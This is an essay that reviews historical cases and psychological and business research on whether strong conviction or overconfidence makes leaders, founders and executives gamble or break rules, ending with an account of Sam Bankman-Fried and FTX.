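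Khomeini persisted with the war. In October 1985, a senior ayatollah, Hossein Ali Montazeri, warned him in *Letter to Ayatollah Khomeini on the conduct and continuation of the war* that the leadership's key decisions had put the revolution in grave danger. The following August, Khomeini told officials that victory was near, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Khomeini Rejects Any Gulf War Arbitration*. When the United Nations called for a ceasefire in July 1987, he refused again. IranWire attributes his confidence partly to the Guards' reports from the front, so he may have been relying on the judgement of the people most committed to fighting on.

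### Committed leaders who held back

A year later Khomeini accepted the ceasefire, calling it a "poisoned chalice". Iraq had driven his troops back, the economy was failing, and the American navy was fighting Iranian forces in the Gulf. According to Farhi, Rafsanjani offered to take the blame and retire, but Khomeini refused and took responsibility himself. Farhi thinks this ensured the Islamic Republic's survival by stopping Khomeini's followers from blaming one another.

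In his message to the nation, *On Accepting UN Security Council Resolution 598*, Khomeini told Muslims to choose between martyrdom and victory, adding that "in our doctrine, both are considered victory" (Iran Data Portal translation). A leader who fully acted on this would value failure as highly as success and fight whatever the odds. Yet Khomeini said it while making peace. He may have believed it about individual soldiers but not about the Islamic Republic, which could not carry on the cause if it was destroyed. The message is a good reason not to predict a leader's choices from his doctrine alone. It is weaker evidence that conviction restrains leaders, since he accepted peace only after six more years of war and a series of defeats.

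In the autumn of 1917, Vladimir Lenin urged his fellow Bolsheviks to seize power by force. Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev, two of his closest colleagues, replied that the party could expect to do well in the coming elections to a Constituent Assembly, and that a failed uprising might destroy both the party and the revolution. The party's Central Committee sided with Lenin by ten votes to two. Its resolution cited a mutiny in the German navy as a sign that revolution was spreading across Europe, which made success seem more likely. It also accused the Russian prime minister, Alexander Kerensky, of planning to surrender Petrograd to the Germans, which made waiting seem more dangerous.

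Within three months of taking power, Lenin was arguing against a gamble. Germany had offered peace in return for a great deal of territory, and many leading Bolsheviks wanted to fight a revolutionary war instead, expecting German workers to join them in revolt. Lenin also hoped for a German revolution, but he did not want to risk the new Soviet state by counting on one in time. At first his colleagues overruled him. The German army then advanced almost unopposed, and Germany demanded still more territory. Lenin threatened to resign, and the Central Committee voted to accept the German terms by seven to four, with four abstentions. Russia gave up Ukraine, Poland and the Baltic provinces under the treaty signed at Brest-Litovsk in March 1918.

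Lenin's convictions and taste for risk probably changed little in those few months, but he had more to lose. In October 1917 the Bolsheviks were out of power and, in his view, running out of time. By January they had a government to protect, so in the threshold model he placed a higher value on the status quo. He could therefore hold the same doctrine while gambling before the revolution and retreating after it.

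Either conviction or ambition could explain Lenin's retreat, because a man who cared only about staying in office would also have wanted to avoid a war he was sure to lose. He also had little choice, as the Russian army had largely fallen apart. He was not cautious at home, however, where his government was repudiating Russia's foreign debts and abolishing private property. The colleagues who wanted to fight on were as committed as he was, and some of them thought he was betraying the revolution.

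### Van Orden's four gambles

Van Orden attributes such gambles to how leaders see their own countries. The theory comes from Jacques Hymans, who used it to explain why some leaders seek nuclear weapons. Leaders who see their nation as fundamentally opposed to another feel fear when dealing with it, and those who also see their nation as its equal or superior feel pride as well. Fear leads them to exaggerate threats, think in simpler terms and act in a hurry, while pride leads them to overrate their strength and their control over events. Van Orden argues that the combination produces "leaps in the dark", hasty decisions that are hard to reverse and have highly uncertain results.

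Van Orden tested this account on Saddam's invasions of Iran in 1980 and Kuwait in 1990, Fidel Castro's acceptance of Soviet nuclear missiles in 1962, and Kim Il-sung's invasion of South Korea in 1950. Saddam's two invasions strongly supported it, while the results for Castro and Kim were mixed. Castro agreed to the missiles within days and seems to have worried little about the Americans discovering them early. But the United States had already backed an invasion of Cuba, so his fear of another was hardly exaggerated.

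Kim's decision shows how hard it can be to identify a leader's motive even from a detailed record. One of his generals recalled that the invasion plan took about a month to draw up and was still unfinished when the war began. It relied on an uprising by 200,000 communists in the South, although the North had received reports that the guerrillas there were exhausted. The American general who led the military advisers in South Korea said 6,000 guerrillas had been killed between November and March, and internal reports put the figure at about 5,000 since October. Kim's army lacked the equipment to cross large rivers quickly, and he did not try to seize the port of Pusan, apparently because he expected local guerrillas to take it for him. He called a minister a fool for warning that the United States might intervene.

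All of this is consistent with fear and pride, but Van Orden acknowledges other explanations for some of it. Stalin and Mao also thought American intervention was unlikely. Kim may have hurried because Mao was planning to invade Taiwan, and whoever moved first might spoil the other's chances. Kim may also have wanted to invade while the southern communists were weak so that he would not have to share the credit for uniting Korea.

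The strong support comes entirely from the case of Saddam Hussein, and other scholars read his decisions differently. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Devil Made Him Do It* summarizes the political scientist Gregory Gause's view that Saddam became more aggressive in 1990 as he began to see threats to his own rule. Van Orden also discusses experiments in which frightened people usually took fewer risks. Hymans would probably answer that fear leads to gambles only when pride accompanies it, but four cases are too few to test how two emotions interact.

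Van Orden's theory is also not quite about ideological conviction, because a leader can feel proud of his nation and afraid of its enemies without wanting to change society. If the theory is right, such leaders are dangerous because of something closer to overconfidence than to doctrine.

### Ideology as a restraint

Studies of rebel groups provide some evidence that shared beliefs can restrain people. In *Inside Rebellion* (2007), the political scientist Jeremy Weinstein contrasted "activist" and "opportunist" rebellions. Activist rebellions start with little money and have to recruit people who believe in the cause and will wait for their reward, while opportunist rebellions have diamonds to sell or a rich foreign sponsor, so they can pay fighters immediately and attract people who want quick gains. Weinstein found that opportunist groups such as Renamo in Mozambique treated civilians much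 worse than activist groups such as the National Resistance Army in Uganda, which depended on villagers' cooperation.

Weinstein's explanation is mainly about money, and he treats belief as partly a result of lacking it. Kai Thaler gave ideology a larger role in *Ideology and Violence in Civil Wars* (2012), which compared armed groups in Mozambique and Angola. He argued that Marxist commitments helped restrain Frelimo in Mozambique and the MPLA in Angola, unlike rivals such as Renamo and UNITA, from violence against civilians. But Frelimo and the MPLA became governments in 1975, and a government has practical reasons to protect its population that insurgents may lack.

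The content of a doctrine also matters. The Shining Path in Peru, which Weinstein counted as largely activist, massacred villagers who resisted it. This fits the statistical link Kim found between exclusionary ideologies and mass killing.

Restraint towards civilians is different from caution about risk. After Frelimo took power, it carried out radical experiments in farming and supported rebels in neighbouring Rhodesia. Levitsky and Way argue that these policies provoked the insurgency that Rhodesia and South Africa then sponsored. Ideology may have made Frelimo's fighters more disciplined and its leaders more willing to take on dangerous enemies.

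### The leaders whom histories leave out

Historians write mostly about leaders who did something dramatic. Levitsky and Way reduced this bias by looking for revolutionary governments that had lasted as little as a day, but their list still omits movements that tried to take power and failed, as well as believers who spent their lives organizing, publishing and contesting elections without ever attempting a revolution. If the Central Committee had listened to Zinoviev and Kamenev in 1917, the Bolsheviks might now be an example of committed people who waited. Van Orden likewise studied four leaders who took the gamble and none who considered one and decided against it.

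Suppose that 80 believers and 20 pragmatists each have a chance to seize power, and that one in ten of each group tries. The two groups are equally likely to gamble, but believers make eight of the ten attempts. A historian who studied only those attempts might easily conclude that conviction had driven the believers to act. To learn that the rates were equal, the historian would also have to study the 90 people who did nothing.

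## Experiments and surveys on strongly held beliefs

Psychologists can recruit people first and then see what they choose, so unlike historians, they need not overlook believers who never took risks. They can also randomly vary one feature of a decision while keeping the rest the same.

### Offers of money for something sacred

The threshold model assumes that a leader can put a value on every outcome, so enough money or safety would compensate him for giving up part of his cause. But some people say there are things they would not give up for any material benefit, which psychologists call sacred values. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested how people with sacred values respond to offers in a real dispute. They surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified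 with Hamas or its smaller ally, Islamic Jihad.

Everyone in the study opposed the compromises on offer, but only some were absolutists, who rejected them no matter how much their own people would gain. Among the settlers, 46% were absolutists about giving up land, while more than 80% of the refugees were absolutists about their right to return to their former homes in Israel.

Each participant read one of three versions of a peace deal, chosen at random. In one experiment with settlers, the basic version had Israel give up 99% of the West Bank and accept a Palestinian state. The second added a US payment to Israel of $1 billion a year for 100 years. The third instead added that the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return.

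The money made the other settlers less angry about the deal and less inclined to support violence against it, as an economist would expect, but it had the opposite effect on the absolutists. The students split in the same way, and absolutist refugees also reacted badly to added benefits. In another experiment with settlers, the added benefit was a life of peace and prosperity, and that backfired too.

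A painful concession by the other side had the opposite effect on absolutists. It roughly halved the odds that students would feel intense anger and disgust, and cut the odds that settlers would intensely support violence by about three-quarters. It did not make people more confident that the deal would be carried out. Absolutists therefore do respond to the terms of a deal, but they seem to care more about whether it honours their values than about what they would gain. In the threshold model, offering a committed leader money to stand down might lower the value he places on doing so.

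Absolutists may not mean what they say. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* (2025), a review of research, describes one study that found many opponents of genetically modified food were absolutists, and later studies that suggested most of these people had not understood the key question or could not give a valid answer to it. Ginges and colleagues also relied on a question about whether any benefit could be large enough. But such confusion would blur the difference between absolutists and other people, so it does not easily explain why the two groups reacted to money in opposite ways.

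### Devoted actors

Later research has looked at what people would sacrifice for a sacred value. *What Sustains Wars* (Atran, 2025) reviews studies of "devoted actors", people who hold a value sacred and whose identity has "fused" with that of a group. To measure fusion, researchers may ask a participant to drag a small circle labelled "Me" towards a large circle that stands for the group. Someone who puts the small circle in the very centre of the large one counts as fused. Participants then rate their willingness to lose a job, go to jail, fight or die.

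In two Moroccan neighbourhoods where jihadist groups had recruited, about a third of the residents surveyed were devoted actors, and only they were more willing than not to make major sacrifices for Islamic law. A survey of 500 people in Gaza in January 2025 found much the same pattern, with devoted actors making up about a fifth. In Taiwan, where the sacred value was democracy, 49% of the 613 people surveyed were devoted actors. They were reservists, first responders and others who would probably be involved if Taiwan were invaded. In Spain, only 12% were devoted actors, and even after being reminded of terrorist threats, they were on balance unwilling to make major sacrifices for democracy.

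Atran reports that a model linking fusion to sacrifice has held up in 17 studies. Most of this work comes from Atran's research group and its partners, so it is better evidence that the group can repeat its results than that others could.

A person also risks nothing by telling a researcher that they would die for a cause. The group tried to address this by offering some participants real money to write "I don't believe in God" on a piece of paper, anonymously, and then burn it. In Iraq, it compared what fighters said with their casualties and time at the front. Fighters from Islamic State and from the PKK, a secular Kurdish movement, were the most willing to make sacrifices by either standard. These checks make it hard to dismiss all such statements as empty talk.

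The group also scanned the brains of people who supported armed jihad. When these people considered violations of their sacred values, they showed less activity in areas associated with weighing costs and benefits, and more in areas associated with following rules. This fits the survey results, but those areas are active in many kinds of thinking, so the scans add only a little evidence.

Social exclusion made people treat some values as sacred that had previously only been important to them. If leaders react the same way, isolating a zealous leader could harden his position.

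A person who will die for a cause will not necessarily try to take power for it. In the threshold model, such devotion makes failure less bad for a leader because he cares less about his own ruin. *Why does Existential Threat Promote Intergroup Violence?*, a study of young Israeli Jews, found another reason poor odds may not deter people. When participants felt that their group's existence was at stake, their support for violence had more to do with justice and meaning than with what the violence would achieve. This resembles the expressive reward in Apolte's account of rebellion, which people receive whether they win or lose.

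Devoted followers can also limit a leader. Researchers asked the most devoted participants to choose between their group and a value the group had abandoned, and these participants chose the value. One Islamic State fighter said he would stop trusting his fellow fighters if they compromised on Islamic law. A leader who depended on such followers would have to keep persuading them that he still served the cause.

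### Overconfidence and extreme opinions

Overconfidence may lead people to hold extreme opinions. Ortoleva and Snowberg (2015), in *Overconfidence in Political Behavior*, suggest that people often fail to notice when several pieces of evidence have the same origin. Someone who sees many unemployed neighbours may conclude that the national economy is collapsing, even though those neighbours all worked at one factory that closed.

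In their model, n pieces of equally good evidence, each with a correlation of ρ with the others, are worth only as much as this number of independent pieces:

κ = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten pieces of evidence with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent ones. A person who thinks the correlation is only 0.1 will treat them as worth 5.3. Suppose the evidence points on average to a position of 10, on a scale where 0 is moderate, and that people start at 0 and give that starting view the weight of one independent piece. Someone who judges the correlation correctly will move to 6.5, while someone who underestimates it will move to 8.4. The second person ends up more extreme and more certain after seeing the same evidence. Members of a close-knit movement could easily make this mistake, because they hear the same argument from many colleagues who learned it from one another.

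Ortoleva and Snowberg used a 2010 national survey of about 2,900 American adults to test whether overconfident people hold more extreme political views. Respondents estimated unemployment and inflation, at the time and a year later, and said how confident they were in each answer. They counted as more overconfident if they were surer than others whose answers were equally accurate. The researchers measured extremeness mainly by combining answers on 18 political issues, such as abortion and gun control. An increase of one standard deviation in overconfidence went with an increase of 12% to 28% of a standard deviation in extremeness, depending on the statistical model.

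The relationship between overconfidence and extremeness is modest. If the top figure were a simple correlation, overconfidence would account for about 8% of the variation in extremeness. But the relationship was as large as the one between extremeness and economic circumstances, and more stable. It also appeared in a 2011 survey that tested general knowledge instead of economics. Overconfidence had no significant relationship with education or income, so there is little reason to expect highly educated people to be free of it.

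Strong political beliefs are linked to overconfidence on both the left and the right. In *Are conservatives overconfident?* (2015), Ortoleva and Snowberg found that American conservatives were more overconfident than liberals in recent election years, but that the two were equally overconfident in 1980 and before.

These surveys cannot show whether overconfidence produces extreme opinions, as the model assumes, or whether people with extreme opinions learn to sound sure of themselves. Extreme opinions also may not be strongly held, and people can be passionately committed to moderate ones.

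### Noticing one's own mistakes

*Metacognitive Failure as a Feature of Those Holding Radical Beliefs* (Rollwage, Dolan and Fleming, 2018) came closer to measuring how firmly people hold their views. Its questionnaires used statements such as "My opinions are right and will stand the test of time" to assess dogmatism and intolerance of opposing opinions. People on the far left and the far right both scored higher than those in between.

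Before answering the questionnaires, participants did a task unrelated to politics. They looked at two patches of flickering dots, decided which contained more, and said how confident they were. The researchers set the difficulty so that each person would be right about 71% of the time, and paid more to those whose confidence matched their accuracy. The first sample had 381 Americans and the second had 417.

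Dogmatic people judged the dots as well as others did and were not significantly more confident overall, but they were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. In a second task, participants saw more dots after making their choice. Dogmatic people gained as much confidence as others from the new evidence when they had chosen correctly, but lost less confidence than others when they had chosen wrongly.

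Both results appeared in both samples, although the second time the researchers used a more lenient test for an effect only in the expected direction. The effects were very small, with dogmatism accounting for 0.8% to 1.5% of the variation. Rollwage and colleagues think the relationship may be stronger for the kind of reasoning involved in politics, and that a small bias could add up as a person meets more evidence. They did not test either suggestion.

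This finding may not contradict Ortoleva and Snowberg, who did find a link with overconfidence, because the two studies measured different things. When people answer only a few questions, a researcher cannot easily distinguish people who are too sure of everything from people who are too sure only when they are wrong. Dogmatic people may belong mostly to the second group.

A leader of the second kind might judge the odds of a gamble about as well as anyone else, but take longer to notice that it was failing. This would fit Khomeini, who continued the war in Iraq for six more years. But judging flickering dots is very different from fighting a war, and his defeats had other causes too.

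### Confidence and the decision to attack

*Dead Certain* (Johnson, McDermott and colleagues, 2012) examines whether overconfident people behave more aggressively, using a wargame experiment first published in 2006. People at linked computers played political leaders trying to resolve a dispute. The men overestimated their chances of success, but the women did not. More overconfident players were more likely to attack.

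The experiment did not randomly assign overconfidence to players, so another trait, such as competitiveness, might explain both the overconfidence and the attacks. Johnson and colleagues also recognized that players may simply have been trying to win a game, which is not what a responsible leader would do in a crisis.

Researchers asked 130 men at a Californian university, most of them students, how they would respond as president to a hijacking, a Taliban resurgence and a possible coup in Latin America. The men could make concessions, negotiate or use force, and they rated how likely their choice was to succeed. Those who chose more aggressive options were more confident (a correlation of 0.19, where 1 would be perfect). The link was clear in the Taliban and Latin American cases but not in the hijacking. General optimism about life made no difference.

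This second study measured confidence, but nobody can say whether it was justified, because the crises were invented. The direction of causation is also uncertain. Because a failed attack does more harm than a failed negotiation, a sensible person might choose force only when success seemed especially likely, and so be more confident whenever he chose it. Johnson and colleagues reject this explanation, partly because Republicans were usually more confident than Democrats who had picked the same option, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

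Conservatism correlated more strongly with aggression, at 0.31, and both links remained when the researchers analysed the two together. But the scale ran from liberal to conservative, so it did not measure strength of belief, and neither did Herre's labels for leaders.

These studies suggest that extreme beliefs may lead to overconfidence, which may lead to aggression, but none of the experiments tested the whole path in the same people. If both links were causal and nothing else connected extremeness to aggression, a rough calculation suggests that a one-standard-deviation increase in extremeness would go with an increase of less than a tenth of a standard deviation in aggression. That difference would be hard to detect in most studies and far too small to predict any one person's behavior.

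### Moral conviction and improper means

The psychologist Linda Skitka has long studied moral conviction, an attitude that a person sees as grounded in a fundamental difference between right and wrong. Two people may feel equally strongly about a tax, but only one may think the other side is immoral. In a review of this research, *The Psychology of Moral Conviction*, Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2021) report that people with moral convictions regard them as objectively and universally true, and are comparatively hard for authorities or friends to influence.

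People with strong convictions are less willing to compromise and more accepting of lying, cheating and violence that would bring about the result they want. Their conviction also makes them more likely to volunteer and take part in politics.

Moral conviction may also weaken respect for fair procedures. In Hidden Brain's *Moral Combat*, Skitka described how people reacted to a US Supreme Court ruling. Many who disagreed with the ruling still accepted it, but those with strong moral convictions did not. People with such convictions considered the court more trustworthy and legitimate if it had ruled their way, and less so if it had not.

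The psychologists Napier and Tyler disputed some of this work, arguing that fair procedures still mattered to people with a moral stake in the outcome. Skitka and Mullen (2008) replied in *Moral Convictions Often Override Concerns* that people's initial views of a procedure's fairness had little or no effect on how they judged the result. They conceded that these views sometimes affected how fair people thought the procedure was afterwards. The safest conclusion is that moral conviction often outweighs concern for fair procedures but does not always eliminate it.

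If leaders react the same way, a board, court or election may lose its authority with a committed leader when it decides against him, even if he respected it before. But people can think less of a court without defying it, and most who are furious about a ruling still obey it.

Resistance to authority can also work against a leader. A takeover would need some people to cooperate, or at least keep quiet, and a trusted chief executive would find it harder to persuade an employee who had a moral conviction against it.

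### Conviction about the rules themselves

A person can also feel moral conviction about a rule, such as the presumption of innocence or the peaceful transfer of power. If he treats the rule as sacred, he should refuse to break it whatever he stands to gain, just as the absolutist settlers refused to exchange land for money. He would then have the kind of absolute limit that, in the threshold model, best protects against a very large prize.

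Studies that test this directly are hard to find. The surveys in Spain and Taiwan asked what people would sacrifice to defend democracy, but someone willing to fight for democracy may still be willing to break its rules in an emergency. A better test would offer committed people a large gain for their cause in return for breaking a rule they had called sacred.

Indirect evidence gives some reason to doubt that such a rule would hold. Some psychologists call these values "pseudo-sacred" because laboratory participants who say they would never trade them often do so if it would save many lives. Atran answers that people in real conflicts have died for their values. But a mission-driven leader who is tempted to seize power is likely to believe that many lives depend on it, as participants did when they traded their values.

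People can also reinterpret a sacred value without admitting that they have given it up. Hamas leaders told Atran that the right of return could remain non-negotiable in principle while Israel readmitted only a token number of refugees, apologized and paid compensation. That flexibility might help end a war, but it could also let a leader who held democracy sacred describe his own rule as a temporary way of protecting it.

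Loyalty to a group may also make people apply rules less strictly. *Mind the Gap* (2026) argues that Americans may judge political violence less harshly when their own side commits it in response to a threat. It found only two earlier studies that explicitly examined this bias, so research on whether people apply their principles impartially to violence is only beginning.

### Evidence from leaders and officials

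Research on devoted actors mainly explains why soldiers, militants and their supporters keep fighting. Atran says it is not meant to model how leaders make strategic decisions. But he and his colleagues did put some of the same hypothetical deals to Israeli and Palestinian leaders. *Reframing Sacred Values*, by Atran and Axelrod, compares the leaders' answers with the public's.

Mousa Abu Marzouk, then deputy chairman of Hamas, rejected a deal without a right of return and became angry when the interviewers added American money for rebuilding. He was more receptive to an Israeli apology, though he said it would be only a beginning. His reactions closely matched those of absolutists in the surveys. But he had heard every version of the deal, whereas each person surveyed had heard only one, and he knew he was speaking for his movement. Showing anger at a bribe is also a good bargaining tactic,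 and Atran acknowledges that talk of peace may have been posturing too.

Atran adds that leaders in the region have tended to turn to violence after public support for it has risen. Their apparent convictions may therefore partly reflect their followers' demands, which would matter less for a leader who answered to nobody.

Johnson and colleagues mention an older study of senior US State Department officials' attitudes to 49 foreign policy crises between 1898 and 1968. Officials who dominated their subordinates and families were more likely to favour threatening or using force, and this one trait predicted their preferences with more than 75% accuracy. Because these officials worked in foreign policy, they are a better guide to leaders than students are. But the result concerns temperament, so it supports the view that some people are more forceful whatever they believe.

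Effects that are small among ordinary people might be larger among leaders, whose views can be far more extreme. Suppose the correlation between extreme opinions and overconfidence is 0.2, and that it holds even for very extreme views. Someone whose views are three standard deviations more extreme than average would then be about 0.6 standard deviations more overconfident, a larger gap than the one Ortoleva and Snowberg found between men and women. But a career that punishes bad judgement might remove the most overconfident people before they reach the top, while one that rewards lucky gambles would promote them.

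## Studies of founders and chief executives

Researchers can observe what founders and chief executives do with their own fortunes instead of asking them about hypothetical choices. Company records cover thousands of these people, but they show only what each person owned and decided, so researchers have to guess at motives.

### Money or control

Founders of young companies often have to choose between getting rich and staying in charge, which Wasserman (2008), in *The founder's dilemma*, calls being "rich" or being "king". Most founders lack money, skills and contacts, and the people who can supply these want shares and a say in decisions. A founder who agrees will probably end up with a more valuable company, but others may then have the power to dismiss him.

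Lew Cirne founded the software company Wily Technology in 1997. Within two years he had given investors three of the five board seats. The board then replaced him with a more experienced chief executive, who later sold the company for $375 million. Cirne admits that he could not have done this himself, but he regretted the decisions that had led to his removal. He funded his next company himself for as long as he could and kept control of its board.

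Wasserman's *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (2017) tested how common the trade-off is between founder control and company value, using surveys of 6,130 American technology and life-science start-ups between 2005 and 2012. Each company scored one point if a founder was still chief executive and another if insiders held most of the board seats. Wasserman reports that each point went with a valuation 17.1% to 22.0% lower, but those percentages are how much more a company was worth with one point fewer. His coefficients imply that valuations were 15% to 18% lower for each point, or 27% to 33% lower for both.

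The lower figure comes from comparing each company with itself at different times, so permanent differences between good and bad companies cannot explain it. It could still partly reflect reverse causation, because investors are more willing to invest in a company that already looks promising. Some founders also keep control only because nobody wants to invest. The trade-off appeared only from a company's third year, which fits Wasserman's view that founders are often well suited to developing a product but less suited to running the larger business that follows.

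Founders who keep control also seem to end up poorer. In a lecture, *Founder's Dilemmas*, Wasserman reported that founders who controlled both the board and the top job held stakes worth 52% as much as those of founders who controlled neither. Some of the founders who gave up control had presumably wanted to keep it, since almost half of founders had lost the top job about four years in, and three-quarters of those had been fired.

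Many founders are therefore willing to give up a good deal for control, but their reasons may differ. One may enjoy being in charge, while another may fear that investors would abandon the company's mission. A founder who cared only about the mission might even hand control to someone more capable. Wasserman studied founders' decisions and left the measurement of their motives to future research.

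A founder who wants control does not necessarily want to take risks, and in an ordinary start-up the person who most wants to stay in charge may be the more cautious one. Wasserman points out that outside investors often press a company to grow as fast as possible, which usually makes complete failure more likely. A founder who turns them away may be protecting the company as well as his own position.

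### Executives who hold their options too long

Stock options give an executive the right to buy his company's shares at a fixed price for a number of years. If that price is $20 and the shares rise to $60, he can make $40 a share by buying and selling at once. Waiting might bring him more, but his salary, his reputation and much of his wealth already depend on the same company. A cautious person would usually take the money well before the options expired and invest it elsewhere, but some chief executives keep their options until the end of the term.

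Malmendier and Tate (2007), in *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, treated this habit as a sign of overconfidence. Among 394 large American companies between 1980 and 1994, the odds of buying another company were 65% higher under an overconfident chief executive. If other chief executives made an acquisition in 10% of years, for example, the overconfident ones would do so in about 15%. Investors also thought less of the overconfident executives' deals. The buyer's shares lost an average of 0.90% over the three days around an announcement, compared with 0.12% under other chief executives.

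Late exercise could also reflect favorable inside information or a taste for risk. But these executives typically lost money by waiting, compared with selling and diversifying, which counts against inside information. Malmendier and Tate think a taste for risk fits poorly with the deals these executives preferred. They tended to buy companies in other lines of business, which spreads risk, and to pay in cash. Overconfidence explains the cash, because an executive who thinks the market undervalues his shares does not want to pay with them. Business journalists were also more likely to describe these executives as confident or optimistic.

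This is one of the few cases in which researchers have separated overconfidence from risk tolerance in people with real power. They could also separate it from ambition, because an executive who buys companies to build an empire at the shareholders' expense has no reason to tie up his own money in the result. The executives who exercised their options late did tie up their money, apparently because they sincerely believed they were making everyone richer, but their sincerity did not make the deals any better.

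Overconfidence had its largest effect in companies with plenty of cash. An overconfident executive who needs outside money may give up a deal because lenders and new shareholders ask for terms he considers unfair, but one with cash can go ahead. Oil income may similarly let revolutionary rulers act without outside money.

Founders seem more overconfident than hired executives. In *Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?*, Lee, Hwang and Chen (2017) compared the two groups in about 1,500 large American companies. Founders used more optimistic language on Twitter and in calls with investors, were more likely to forecast earnings that turned out too high, and exercised their options in ways that suggested they thought their shares were undervalued. Optimistic language may be salesmanship, so the forecasts, which can be checked against actual earnings, are probably the best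 evidence.

In a large survey of Chinese chief executives, *Does Founder CEO Status Affect Firm Risk Taking?* found that founders took more risks with their companies than hired executives did, which the researchers attributed to overconfidence. The difference was smaller where the chief executive also chaired the board. This counts against the idea that founders take more risks simply because nobody can stop them.

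Founders have often benefited from boldness. Fahlenbrach (2009), in *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance*, found that founders ran 11% of the largest public companies in the United States. Their companies spent more on research and equipment than other companies did, and an investor who had held shares in all of them from 1993 to 2002 would have beaten the market comfortably. They also made acquisitions closer to their existing business, unlike Malmendier and Tate's overconfident executives. But founders who still run giant companies are those whose early gambles succeeded, and the data leave out the many who took similar risks and failed. Like successful rebels, the founders who succeeded may credit their own judgement for what was partly luck.

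### Why profit-seekers gamble

Profit-seekers can be reckless too, especially if somebody else will bear the losses. Boards deliberately create this situation by granting stock options, because they worry that executives are too cautious. An option pays its owner when the shares rise but costs him nothing when they fall.

Suppose a chief executive has options to buy shares at today's price of $100. A safe project would raise the price to $110. A risky one has an even chance of raising it to $150 or lowering it to $50, so on average it would leave the price unchanged. Shareholders should prefer the safe project. But the executive would make $10 a share from the safe project and an average of $25 from the risky one.

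In *Swinging for the fences* (2007), Gerard Sanders and Donald Hambrick examined whether executives behave this way. According to a summary by BYU, Sanders's university, they measured how much of the chief executive's pay came from stock options over three years at 950 American companies, how much each company invested in the fourth year, and how it performed in the fifth. When options made up at least half of the pay, 10.1% of companies had big losses for shareholders and 6.8% had big gains. When options made up a fifth or less, big gains were more common than big losses.

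Sanders and Hambrick suggest that executives with many stock options choose long shots and pay too little attention to early signs of failure. Results were less lopsided when the chief executive owned many ordinary shares and so, like any other shareholder, lost money when their price fell. Most founders hold their wealth in shares.

Companies that plan to take big risks may also choose to pay in options, so these figures do not prove that options cause the risk-taking. A study with almost the same title, *Swinging for the Fences* (2013), by Kelly Shue and Richard Townsend, avoided this problem by using changes in option pay that came from the timing of multi-year grants rather than the company's prospects. A 10% increase in the value of new options made the company's share price 2% to 6% more volatile, largely because the company borrowed more. Options therefore cause some risk-taking, but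 much less than their harshest critics suppose.

Gains that executives already have on paper, however, reduce risk-taking. Chief Executive's *Stock Market’s Rise May Be Producing Crop of Very Cautious CEOs* describes research by Geoffrey Martin, Luis Gomez-Mejia and Robert Wiseman that distinguished executives' existing paper gains on stock options from the gains they might make later. A large increase in possible future gains was associated with 33% more risk-taking. But when existing gains rose from an average of $13.5 million to $42.5 million, risk-taking was 18% lower. In the threshold model, a profit-seeker likewise needs better odds as he grows richer and has more to lose.

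Limited liability also lets owners take risks at other people's expense. Shareholders can lose what they invested in a company, but they do not have to pay its remaining debts. Suppose a company has $90 million and owes $100 million. If it closes today, the lenders get $90 million and the owners get nothing. If it instead stakes everything on a venture, it has a 20% chance of ending up with $200 million and an 80% chance of ending up with $20 million. The owners would then get $20 million on average, and the lenders $36 million. The venture lowers the company's expected value by more than a third, but the owners gain from it. Failure leaves them no worse off than closing today, so their threshold probability is zero.

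Executives are not quite as free as this suggests, because they may lose their job or reputation if such a gamble fails. Limited liability also does not protect them from prosecution. A desperate executive who stays within the law has little to lose by gambling, but one who lies to lenders to keep the company going risks prison.

### Founders with a mission

Few studies compare mission-driven founders with others on their willingness to take risks, and fewer still compare them on misconduct. One of the more direct studies, by Brigitte Hoogendoorn, Peter van der Zwan and Roy Thurik (2019), used surveys of about 3,000 actual and prospective business owners in 33 countries. Those who wanted to meet a social or environmental need did not differ significantly from the rest in their attitudes to risk, but they were more afraid of personal failure. This is mild evidence against the idea that idealists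 are naturally drawn to risk. But most of the people surveyed had small businesses, and few would have thought the fate of the world depended on them.

Studies of start-ups with professional investors may also miss the most committed founders. Wasserman cites interviews in which two founders said they had struggled to raise funding because investors thought they cared too little about making money. But founders with mixed motives are common. In research on MIT graduates who started technology companies, independence and challenge mattered more to them than financial gain.

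The closest experiment on misconduct was done with workers rather than founders. The economists John List and Fatemeh Momeni hired people online for a short task and told some of them that the employer was giving money to charity. Those workers cheated more than the others. List and Momeni attributed this to "moral licensing", in which people who feel they have done some good allow themselves to do something bad. A founder who has pledged his fortune to good causes might do the same. But the workers were cheating over trivial sums, and the experiment did not test whether they believed in the charity.

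### Sam Bankman-Fried and FTX

Bankman-Fried claimed to want money only for the good it could do, and he publicly explained how this affected the risks he took. As a student he had adopted the ideas of effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. He became a trader to give away most of his earnings. He founded the trading firm Alameda Research in 2017, and in 2019 he opened FTX, an exchange where customers could buy and store cryptocurrency.

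In a Twitter thread in December 2020, Bankman-Fried imagined having $100,000 and being offered a bet with a 10% chance of paying 10,000 times the stake. Someone who values money logarithmically would bet about $10,000. He wrote that he would bet about $50,000 because he planned to give his money away, which made his utility closer to linear. Someone with exactly linear utility would bet the whole $100,000.

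In March 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried on a podcast whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying the existing one, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried said yes, provided that the new Earths were separate from the first and as valuable. Cowen objected that someone who kept playing would almost certainly end up with nothing. Bankman-Fried answered that he might instead end up with an "enormously valuable existence".

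Both of them were right about the arithmetic. Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 1.02, so after ten rounds the average is 1.22. But the chance that anything is left is 0.51 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 840. If anything is left, there are 1,024 Earths. Someone who cares only about the average should continue, however small the chance of survival becomes. Most people see this as a reason to care about more than the average.

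By then, FTX was already letting Alameda use its customers' deposits. Gary Wang, who co-founded FTX with Bankman-Fried, testified that he had changed its software on Bankman-Fried's instructions so that Alameda could withdraw more than it had. In June 2022, after a crash in cryptocurrency prices, lenders asked Alameda for their money back. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that Bankman-Fried told her to repay them with customers' money and that she sent one lender a misleading balance sheet. In November, customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX could not pay them.

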